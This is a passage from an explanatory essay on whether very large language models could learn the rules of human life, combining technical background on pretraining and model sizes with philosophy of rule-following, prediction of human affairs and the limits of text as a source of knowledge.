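# Would language models with trillions of parameters learn the underlying rules of human existence?

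## The claim and the argument behind it

In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joked about GPT-3, a program that OpenAI had trained to predict text and the largest neural network anyone had trained up to then. Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that anyone who extrapolated from GPT-3's performance would conclude that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". The writer Gwern Branwen quotes the line in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what happens when such programs grow.

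The number is 2 to the power 42, or 4,398,046,511,104. In Douglas Adams's comic series *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, hyper-intelligent beings ask a computer for the answer to life, the universe and everything. It calculates for seven and a half million years and returns 42. The answer is no use to them because they never knew the question.

People do take the extrapolation itself seriously. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on the same quantity of text. Prediction improved steadily with size, and the improvement had not tailed off at the largest model. Hinton's figure is about 25 times the size of that model, which is fewer than five further doublings after a series that had already covered ten. The training text is mostly by people, about people. A program that keeps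 getting better at predicting it will at some point have learned all it can from spelling and grammar, and then, the argument goes, it can improve only by learning how people and their affairs work.

Hinton's view was more guarded than the joke. In an interview from the same year, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", so size alone would not be enough.

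### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a current model has a fixed list of them, often more than a hundred thousand long. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities the network outputs depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. These start out random, and training changes them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more probable.

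Poole and Mackworth (2023) calculate in *Large Language Models* that a person who read a 400-page book every day would need about 2,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion, which would take about 100,000 years to read at the same pace. Some of that text is no longer in its original human wording. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), a second language model rephrased some of the better material so that Kimi K2 could train on it more than once without merely memorising it.

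The measure of success in pretraining is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the true next token. Take the words "She put the ice cream back in the freezer so that it would not", and suppose the next word in the source is "melt". The surprise is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model had given to "melt":

- a model that gave it a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit
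- a model that gave it 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits
- a model that was certain of it would have a surprise of 0.

The loss is the average of this over millions of tokens, and lower is better. Many researchers use the natural logarithm and count in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Kimi K2's engineers compared designs by the computation each one needed to reach a loss of 1.5. If that figure is in nats, as is usual, a model at that level gives the true next token a probability of about 22% on average (using the geometric mean), which is high given how many tokens there are to choose from. The loss can't reach zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, neither a reader nor a model could be sure of a new character's surname in a novel before seeing it. Researchers call the part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability irreducible, and the part that a better model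 could remove reducible.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only predicts text. Companies then train it further to act as an assistant or to finish tasks, and people who use AI products almost always use a model that has had this further training. This complicates any argument based on what current systems can do. Mistral, a French company, previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026 and then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for successful results. Over those weeks, its score on a test of programming work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The gain did not come from adding parameters, since the model still had a trillion, or from predicting more human writing.

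### Models past a trillion parameters

When Hinton made the joke, no published model had a trillion parameters. Google's Switch Transformer became the first to pass that mark at the start of 2021, with 1.6 trillion, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed with WuDao 2.0, at 1.75 trillion. But *Trillions of Parameters*, a 2021 review, points out that models with at most hundreds of billions of parameters still led the rankings for language tasks.

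The trillion-parameter models that people now use came later. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion. K2's successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion, and Kimi (2026) announced it in July 2026 as the first open model of its size. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters three days later.

Each of these totals is the number of parameters a model stores, and it should be read alongside the active count, which is the number that take part in predicting a given token. The two differ because the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Large parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and for each token a small routing component selects a few of them and leaves the others idle. Nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as law or cookery; the division of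 labour forms in training. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 for any one token. Kimi K3 uses 16 out of 896, plus 2 that are always on.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |

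The active count for K3 comes from the model card that Kimi published with the weights, the file of trained parameters. The table gives the figure for the released version of Mistral Large 4. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) gives 49 billion for the preview three weeks before the release.

A model's size can mean its total parameters or only its active ones. By active parameters, K3 is smaller than GPT-3, but that count leaves out the idle parameters, which also improve the model, even if by less than the same number would in a model that used them all. In tests for K2, Moonshot's engineers held the number of active parameters fixed and added experts, so that a smaller fraction was in use at any moment, and the loss kept falling. With 48 experts for each one in use, training reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less computation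 than with 8 for each one in use.

Training text has grown much faster than active parameter counts. Multiplying active parameters by training tokens gives a rough estimate of the computation used in training. By this measure, K2's training took nearly ten times as much computation as GPT-3's, even though K2 uses less than a fifth as many parameters at a time.

K3's total parameter count is 64% of Hinton's number, and its active parameter count is 1/42 of it.

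The table omits the strongest models because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly do not publish the sizes of their leading systems. Unofficial figures circulate, but they deserve very little trust. In June 2026, a fictional Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" spread across social media with invented test results, and some versions of the joke gave it more than 30 trillion parameters. The missing sizes matter because Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails the best closed models of its time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that lead comes from scale.

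The open models make up for some of this. Anyone with enough hardware can download them and examine their weights, and Moonshot released K2's base model as well as the finished assistant. The question of what models with trillions of parameters would learn is therefore partly about models that already exist.

### The argument in five premises

Hinton's line is a joke and contains no argument, but people have argued for the same idea as follows.

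1. Human life has underlying rules: regularities that generate what people do and that are far more compact than a record of everything they have done.
2. Text carries enough information about these rules for something that has only text to recover them.
3. A good enough predictor of text must represent the rules internally, because no shortcut predicts as well.
4. More parameters and more training tokens yield a predictor that is good enough.
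5. To represent the rules is to understand them.

If all five hold, a large enough language model with enough text would come to understand how human life works.

Few people accept every premise, and critics reject different ones. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill accepted something like the first, arguing that human conduct follows laws even if nobody can apply them exactly. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre denied that social science had found any such laws and thought human affairs were unpredictable in principle. Gwern supports the second premise, holding that people's writings implicitly encode logic, causality and history, but a 2023 article in The Atlantic, quoted in *ChatGPT and scaling maximalists*, raised the possibility that human-level intelligence also needs sight, sound or a body. Gwern and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defend the third premise by arguing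 that the last improvements in prediction require real knowledge of the world. The linguist Emily Bender, who with her colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", rejects it.

The fourth premise has had the most support from people who build the systems. Sutskever told the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who can collect a large amount of data for a task will get very good results on it. At a workshop on GPT-3, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant remarked that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several others expected it to continue well beyond GPT-3. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted in the Atlantic article that any feasible amount of scaling would be enough. Models have improved enormously since then,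 but not by scaling alone, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. Hinton agreed with Davis on this point in 2020, when he said that breakthroughs were needed.

By 2023, Hinton held the opposite view on the fifth premise. Joshua Rothman, who had profiled him for The New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that, in Hinton's view, people have invented "a machine that can think the way we can". The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise decades before large language models existed, arguing that a system can handle symbols correctly by rule and still understand nothing.

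The argument is less certain than any one of its premises because it needs all of them to be true. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If only the fifth fails, a machine could still contain the rules of human life and apply them correctly, and the dispute would be over what to call it. If the third fails, a machine could be a superb predictor without containing any such rules.

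Only the fourth premise depends on model size. If writing leaves out something essential about how people live, a model with ten times the parameters will not learn it. If there are no rules to find, a larger model will only store more particular facts.

The argument also uses "good enough" in both its third and fourth premises, and the phrase has to mean the same thing in each. The third premise is easiest to believe if it means perfect prediction, even on trick questions, while the fourth is easiest to believe if it means a modest target, such as lowering the loss by another few hundredths. Gwern recognized this difficulty when writing about GPT-3. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but that does not show that any real model will reach such a loss, and a real model might instead use its capacity to learn more and more literal facts. The conclusion follows only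 if some level of prediction is demanding enough to force the model to learn the rules and still achievable with the text and computation that people can supply.

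## What "the underlying rules of human existence" could mean

The argument starts from the premise that human life has underlying rules. "Rule" has several meanings, and the premise is much more plausible for some than for others.

On Monday, Maria promises her neighbour Tom that she will drive him to the hospital on Friday morning, but she doesn't come. Someone who thinks there are rules behind an ordinary event like this could mean at least five different things by "rules".

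The rules could be strict laws of behaviour, which have no exceptions, like the laws of planetary motion. Given a full description of Maria and her circumstances, such a law would determine whether she drives Tom. To capture the law, a predictor would have to represent it and have the right measurements to put into it. The predictor would then be right about Maria every time. A single wrong prediction from correct measurements would show that the law was false.

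A statistical regularity is less demanding. Perhaps people keep nine out of ten promises of this kind, fewer when the favour is large and more when they expect to see the other person again. Maria's absence doesn't refute that. To capture the regularity, a predictor would have to give probabilities that match the frequencies, so that people keep about 90% of the promises it gives a 90% chance of being kept. It would also have to distinguish people who are likely to keep their promises from people who aren't, because a predictor that gave everyone the average probability would match the frequencies but be of little use.

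A promise also puts Maria under an obligation. The norm that people should keep their promises still applies after she breaks hers, which is why Tom can blame her, whereas a real exception to a supposed law of nature would show that it isn't a law. But Tom has no complaint if he told Maria on Thursday not to bother, or if she was in an ambulance herself, and a promise made at gunpoint doesn't bind anyone. A predictor that had learned the norm would judge such cases as competent people do, including cases unlike any in its training data, but it could still be wrong about whether Maria would turn up.

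The rules could also include practical know-how, such as the skill Maria needs to apologize well. A good apology depends on timing, tone and how much to explain, and most people who can make one couldn't say how they do it. The same goes for recognizing that "I'll see what I can do" is not quite a promise, or sensing when it would be petty to hold a friend to one. Capturing this know-how means doing these things well in new situations, and doesn't require anyone to be able to write the skill down.

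Finally, somebody might ask why Maria should care about keeping her word at all, or what kind of life is worth living. This is closest to what the beings in Douglas Adams's story wanted from their computer. Among the many answers is Alasdair MacIntyre's, which follows Aristotle in holding that human beings have a purpose and that the virtues are the qualities they need to achieve it. A predictor could capture the answers people have given by representing them accurately. It could capture the right answer only if there is one, and no record of what people do or believe can settle by itself whether there is.

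### Following a rule and merely fitting one

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of research on artificial intelligence, separated rules that describe behaviour from rules that produce it. He pointed out that astronomers describe the motion of the planets with differential equations, but the planets don't solve them. He also noted that the path of a cyclist staying upright fits a rule. It is a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curves are a quarter as sharp. Riders don't consciously apply this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they apply it unconsciously.

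Keeping a promise, by contrast, can involve following a norm. If Maria drives Tom to the hospital on Friday because she promised to, the norm is part of her reason, and she can check her conduct against it. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes rule-following as a cluster of cases in which something general seems both to guide people and to constrain them as they act. If Maria forgets her promise but happens to be driving to the hospital that day, and gives Tom a lift when she sees him at the gate, she acts in line with the norm without following it. The two cases would look the same to someone watching from the street.

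Dreyfus discusses a related distinction that Alan Turing made between "rules of conduct", which set out what a person should do, and "laws of behavior", which describe what the person would do. Turing accepted that nobody could write rules of conduct for every conceivable situation, but he thought it much harder to be sure that there were no complete laws of behavior. Dreyfus asked why the burden of proof should fall on people who doubt such laws and not on those who believe in them.

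Even if a person is following a rule, an observer may not be able to work out which one from the person's behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in his *Philosophical Investigations*, where he wrote that any course of action can be made to fit a rule. Sanson's *Meaning and Rule-Following* illustrates it with the task of continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious rule, 2n, gives 10 as the fifth number. But the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, because the product is zero for the first four values of n, and it gives 34 as the fifth number. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant can make the fifth number anything.

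Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) illustrates the problem with a famous example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains in detail. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, in which case she should have answered 5.

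Her past sums can't decide it. There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and if she had worked through them all, she would have given the same answers under either rule. Nor is 57 special:

| Sum | Plus | Quus with a cut-off at 57 | Quus with a cut-off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 150 and 20 | 170 | 5 | 5 |

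Once she has added 68 and 57 to get 125, the sceptic can move the cut-off to 100, then to a million, and so on for ever, so any finite list of sums fits infinitely many rules. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion was "absolutely wild". But it is not logically impossible, so some fact about her should rule it out. He argued that every candidate fails. For instance, an instruction she had memorised wouldn't rule it out, because its words could also have a nonstandard meaning.

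The most popular candidate is her disposition. On this view, she meant plus because she would have answered 125 if asked. The encyclopedia's entry sets out three problems with this, one of which is that people are finite. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can put the cut-off there. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, and that a person's disposition to add might extend in the same way. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to answer those sums.

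The dispositional account also has trouble with error. If Smith always forgets to carry, she answers 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions settled what she meant, 28 would be the correct answer to the question as she understood it, and she could never make a systematic mistake. Kripke's remaining objection was that a disposition concerns what she *will* answer, whereas meaning addition concerns what she *should* answer. Philosophers still disagree about this objection, and several deny that meaning brings any obligations.

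Pretraining trains a language model to predict what people write next, whether or not it is correct, so a model that predicts well should give a high probability to 28 when it is given Smith's homework. Her answers are consistent with two ways the model might represent her arithmetic. It might represent addition and, separately, her habit of dropping the carry, or it might represent one odd operation that produces the same digits.

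Writing also contains enormous numbers of corrections, complaints and excuses, which are evidence about norms that a list of sums can't provide. For example, a teacher puts a cross beside 28, and Smith writes that she forgot to carry. Kripke's sceptic would say that the corrections are finite too and also fit endlessly many rules, but the same is true of everything a child hears from its teachers, so the problem isn't specific to machines. Kripke's own answer, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was that a community counts someone as meaning addition when their answers agree with everyone else's often enough and their mistakes look like recognisable slips. Examiners can apply that test to a network as easily as to a pupil, although critics doubt that this kind of agreement is enough for meaning.

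### Whether psychology has strict laws

The best-known argument against strict laws of behaviour is in Donald Davidson's paper "Mental Events" (1970). Davidson began with three claims, which Closer to Truth's *Davidson's Anomalous Monism* lists:

1. Mental events cause physical events. Maria remembers her promise, and her hand goes to the car keys.
2. Causation requires laws. If one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair.
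3. No strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

The claims seem to contradict each other, because the first two together require a law that covers Maria's memory and her hand. Davidson answered that such a law exists but belongs to physics. It applies to her remembering only because that event is also a physical event, and it doesn't mention promises or memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that most earlier philosophers who identified mind with brain thought they first had to find laws linking types of mental state to types of brain state. Davidson instead used the absence of such laws to argue for the identity.

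Davidson's case for the third claim depends on how people explain one another. When Maria fails to appear, Tom may decide that she forgot, that she thought he had cancelled, or that she never meant to come. He chooses in light of everything else he believes about her, and he will prefer an explanation that makes her a fairly coherent person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* presents this as a question of method, about how far we must use our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rational behaviour to explain what others do. Physicists don't have to make the objects they study seem rational. Davidson concluded that no exceptionless law could connect mental and physical descriptions, because the two have to meet such different standards.

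He also doubted that psychology could have strict laws of its own, because events outside psychology affect what people do. A flat tyre can keep Maria at home whatever she believes and wants, so any law about promises and intentions needs the condition "provided nothing else gets in the way", and nobody can list everything that might.

The point about flat tyres is hard to answer. The step from different standards to no exact laws is weaker, since two descriptions could be governed by different standards and still correspond exactly. But even if Davidson was right about both, his conclusion covers only strict laws. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, distinguishes these from generalisations that are only probable or that hold other things being equal. "People usually keep promises to their neighbours" is one of those generalisations, and Davidson had no objection to them. A language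 model outputs probabilities, so it doesn't need laws without exceptions.

A predictor that skipped psychology and simulated Maria using physical laws would need detailed measurements of her body and surroundings, which no collection of text contains. Dreyfus accepted that human bodies obey physical laws, but he pointed out that nobody was trying to compute a person's movements from them, and he suspected that it might be impossible. He cited Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass, though that limit may not rule out simulating one person.

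Peter Winch reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He started from the idea that behaviour has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way of doing it, and so only if rules govern it. A regularity is the same thing happening again, so something has to determine what counts as the same. Scientists decide this in physics, but in social life the participants have already decided it. Saying "I'll be there", nodding and signing a form can all be the same act, a promise, because people treat them as promises. Anyone who studies promising therefore has to learn the participants' concepts, but those concepts don't determine what will happen. Someone who understands what a promise is can make one and then keep it, break it or argue that it didn't count. Winch thought that understanding a society was more like learning a language than discovering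 laws of nature.

*Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch* finds problems in the claim that rules govern all meaningful behaviour. For example, it is hard to say what rule someone would break by going for a walk wrongly. According to *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000), Winch's claims about understanding individuals are persuasive, but none of his claims about whole societies is well established. Even if only an insider's concepts pick out a broken promise, one can still count broken promises. Winch's objection is strongest against an observer who brings foreign categories. A language model learns from the participants' own words, so it at least works with the vocabulary Winch thought essential.

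### Why human affairs are hard to foresee

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody could predict the course of history. His target was historicism, by which he meant theories that claim to have found laws of historical development and to know the next stage. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. Its main steps are these:

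1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

For Popper it followed that no scientific theory of historical development could serve as a basis for prediction.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which the post illustrates with the internet. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", could predict its own future results.

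That wording doesn't rule out a fast machine predicting what a slower scientist will find. But the machine would have to make the discovery itself to do so, and it then couldn't foresee its own next results, which would also be part of history. It is also unclear how much this limits predictions about everyone else. A discovery changes history only when people take it up, and whether they do depends on what they need and can afford, which may be easier to predict than the discovery.

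Popper said his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the outcome, and that economists, for instance, could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. The post connects this with the work of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and checks them against historical data. Turchin calls this scientific prediction and distinguishes it from prophecy, an unconditional statement about what will happen. In Maria's case, nobody in 1800 could have foreseen that people would one day excuse a missed appointment by saying their phone had died. But Popper's argument gives no reason to doubt that people in 1800, like people now, were more likely to break a promise when keeping it was expensive.

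MacIntyre took over Popper's point in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) and made it one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs:

- Radical new ideas. To predict the invention of the wheel, someone would have to say what a wheel was, and would thereby have invented it.
- Decisions not yet made. While Maria is still making up her mind, she can't predict what she will decide, nor can she predict whatever in other people's lives depends on it.
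- The game-like side of social life. People try to guess what others will do while hiding or disguising their own plans, and they are usually playing several such games at once, with no fixed list of players.
- Pure chance. Small accidents can have large effects, as in the old remark that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been a different length.

These don't all limit prediction in the same way. An outside observer who knew Maria well might predict her decision before she made it, as MacIntyre recognised, although the observer still couldn't predict their own undecided actions. Games can make single moves unpredictable while the totals stay very regular. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose at random. The next throw of a player who does this is unpredictable, but about a third of their throws will be rock. A chance event spoils a forecast of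 one outcome but usually has little effect on an average over thousands of people.

MacIntyre thought life was partly predictable, and he listed what people can predict. They schedule and coordinate their activities, so we can generally say where most of them will be at ten on a Tuesday morning. They know statistical regularities, such as more colds in winter, often without knowing the causes. They know that natural events like droughts and snowstorms limit what anyone can do. They also know some causal regularities in social life, for example that the class a child is born into affects its chances of education. MacIntyre insisted only that social scientists' generalisations are not laws. Researchers keep accepting them despite known counterexamples, and nobody can say exactly how far they apply.

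Ian Hacking raised a further difficulty, which is that people can read what researchers write about them. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he wrote that the people whom scientists classify are "moving targets because our investigations interact with them", and he called this the looping effect. Unlike a quark, which behaves the same whatever physicists call it, a person who learns that she belongs to a recognised type may start to behave more like the type, or deliberately less, and the original description may then stop being accurate. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* gives the example of patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, who often came to show the traits that people expected of it, and this seemed to confirm the classification.

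If psychologists announced that some people were "serial promise-breakers", with a typical childhood and a typical set of excuses, Maria might recognise herself and reform, or she might feel that she now had an explanation and stop trying. Any law about serial promise-breakers would then hold only for a time. Not every classification loops in this way. Being classed as born in March, for example, makes little difference to how people act. Where looping does occur, it may follow patterns that researchers can study. Hacking's argument weakens the hope of learning a fixed list of facts about kinds of people. A model whose training text stops at a certain date has learned about people up to then, and some of them will have changed since, partly because of what others wrote about them.

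### Skills without a theory

Unlike the other critics, Dreyfus was writing about computer programs. Researchers in his day tried to make machines intelligent by writing rules for them, and he thought they relied on two assumptions. One was that people follow such rules, perhaps unconsciously, when they think. The other, which needs less evidence, was that rules could describe all intelligent behaviour well enough for a machine to reproduce it, whether or not people follow them.

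Dreyfus used a regress argument from Wittgenstein against both. To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that it fits the situation. "Keep your promises" is no use to someone who can't tell a promise from a polite remark. If recognising the situation takes another rule, applying that rule takes a further one, without end. People do manage to stop somewhere. Dreyfus thought they could because they are already involved in a situation, with purposes that make one interpretation evident. A computer program could stop only at data that needed no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card, and he doubted that the human world was made up of such data.

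His best example was the sentence "The idea is in the pen." In a conversation about promising authors, a listener understands it at once. A program with rules about which physical objects fit into pig pens, playpens and fountain pens could only reject the sentence or guess. The programmer might add a rule for unusual uses of "in", but speakers could break that rule too and still be understood.

This argument has held up well as a criticism of hand-written rules, but it has much less force against language models, because nobody writes the rules for them. A current model easily explains the sentence about the pen. The computer running the model does follow strict rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules of English. Dreyfus saw this possibility himself in 1972, when he remarked in passing that a neural network might be able to recognise a melody, if any machine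 could.

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that research based on written rules was failing because it wrongly assumed that every subject must have a theory. They suggested that there might be no theory of common sense about the physical world. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn typical responses to typical cases, and the same could be true of the social world. They described this know-how as knowing what to do "in a vast number of special cases". A network could in principle acquire it from examples, without being given a theory or producing one.

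One of Hinton's early networks learned family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no clear interpretation. With some random starting values, the network seemed to learn the relationships without obviously using those features.

If social skill really consists of responses to a vast number of cases, that supports the case for capable language models but weakens the argument that they learn underlying rules. The premise requires regularities far more compact than a record of what people have done. A network could become very good at social skill even if no such regularities existed.

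The brothers' doubt about networks was an engineering version of Kripke's problem. A useful network has to treat new inputs as it treated earlier ones "of the same type", but the type can be defined in more than one way. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may say that it has failed to generalise. One could equally say that it had always used a different definition of the type, which gave the expected answers until now. People mostly agree about which continuation is simple and reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to share that sense. Their conjecture looks too strong for language, since current models often continue a conversation in a way people find natural. It remains a reasonable worry about unfamiliar situations, because agreement on all past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones.

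### Which of these a text predictor could capture

A language model can't use strict laws to predict what people will do. If Davidson was right, no strict laws describe behaviour in terms of promises and intentions. A model can learn the laws of physics from textbooks, but it can't apply them to a particular person without measurements that nobody has written down.

Statistical regularities are in principle the easiest kind of rule for a language model to learn, because pretraining consists of matching probabilities to frequencies. But these are frequencies in text, and people write more about broken promises than kept ones. A model would have to correct for that to learn how often things happen in life.

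It could also learn what norms require. People have written down a huge number of accusations, excuses, apologies and verdicts, and predicting how such a passage continues often depends on who was in the wrong. The quus example shows that no amount of this text logically determines a single reading of a norm, but human learners are in the same position. However, a model could know what a norm requires without being bound by it. For example, it could predict perfectly what Tom would say to Maria without having made a promise to anyone.

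Whether a language model could learn know-how depends on the skill. A text predictor could learn to word an apology, since the apology is itself text, but not to ride a bicycle or notice from Tom's face that the apology has gone on long enough. Even learning a skill wouldn't show that the model had found any rules, for the reason Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave.

A model could learn what Aristotle and thousands of others have thought about the purpose of life, and could predict which view a given writer would defend. Even if one of those views is correct, pretraining does not favour it for being correct, because a model lowers its loss by predicting what the writer will say, right or wrong.

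## How much of human life gets into text

The second premise requires text alone to hold enough information to recover the rules of human life. Model size doesn't affect whether it does. If two worlds differed in some way but the people in both wrote exactly the same things, a model that had only their writing couldn't tell which world the writing came from, however many parameters it had.

In a mirror image of our world, most people would use the hand on the other side of the body but still call it the right hand, and all their books and letters would contain the same words in the same order as ours. A model that has only text therefore can't know which side is the left. This hardly matters for human affairs, because text still conveys that British drivers keep to the left and what happens to those who don't. The premise is doubtful only if text leaves out rules that people live by.

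### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller make the best-known argument that text is not enough in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. These intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. They argue that a system given only the expressions cannot learn this relation.

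In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies accurately and knows which words occur in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

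1. A makes small talk about her day. The octopus copes, because replies of this kind only have to hang together.
2. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
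3. A bear attacks. A has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to tell her, and A would notice the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model produces usable advice because its training text includes many accounts of bears, sticks and people defending themselves.

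The octopus has read only two people's chat, and it has never seen a bear. More text would fix the first problem. Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and argued that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that a learner with only text can do nothing except memorise, and current models answer questions that nobody has asked before. More text still wouldn't show the octopus what the words refer to, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

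Bender and Koller give a more revealing example from programming, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They think it would fail because it has never seen a program run. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner might get the meaning from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Nobody points out the tests to a model in pretraining, yet current models can work out what many short programs will do. Stories, letters and court reports resemble unit tests in that they repeatedly describe what somebody did and what happened next.

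### What people leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a reason to expect gaps in what people write. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and Polanyi called the knowledge we cannot tell tacit. Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Polanyi added that witnesses could convey much of what they knew about a face by choosing from a police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, but a learner restricted to words would miss what those pictures convey.

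Some tacit knowledge does get into text, though. Most English speakers can't explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but they follow the rule in almost everything they write, and language models have learned it from their writing. People also use tacit knowledge when they word an apology, and the text shows the result. But a midwife uses much of her knowledge through her hands, so a handbook of midwifery contains only the part that somebody managed to put into words.

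People also leave out things they could easily say, because their readers already know them. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, call the resulting mismatch reporting bias. They demonstrated it with Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
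| breathed | 725,034 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts reflected how often things happen, people would murder seven times as often as they blink and breathe in almost six times as often as they breathe out. Maria, who promised to drive her neighbour to the hospital, would have a 94% chance of being late.

A model doesn't have to assume that things happen as often as people write about them. The web also contains medical pages on how often people blink and official figures on late trains, and an apology for lateness makes sense only if people expect punctuality. A model that took account of why people write things could use such evidence to correct the bias, but only where the evidence exists. Hardly anyone records, for example, how often neighbours keep small promises.

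In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large quantity of data makes up for such omissions in models that learn from captioned images. Someone who captions a photo usually writes "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the longer version suggests that the positions matter. The researchers searched LAION, a web collection of captioned images, for words about position and checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 0.1% of the captions described a spatial relation, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

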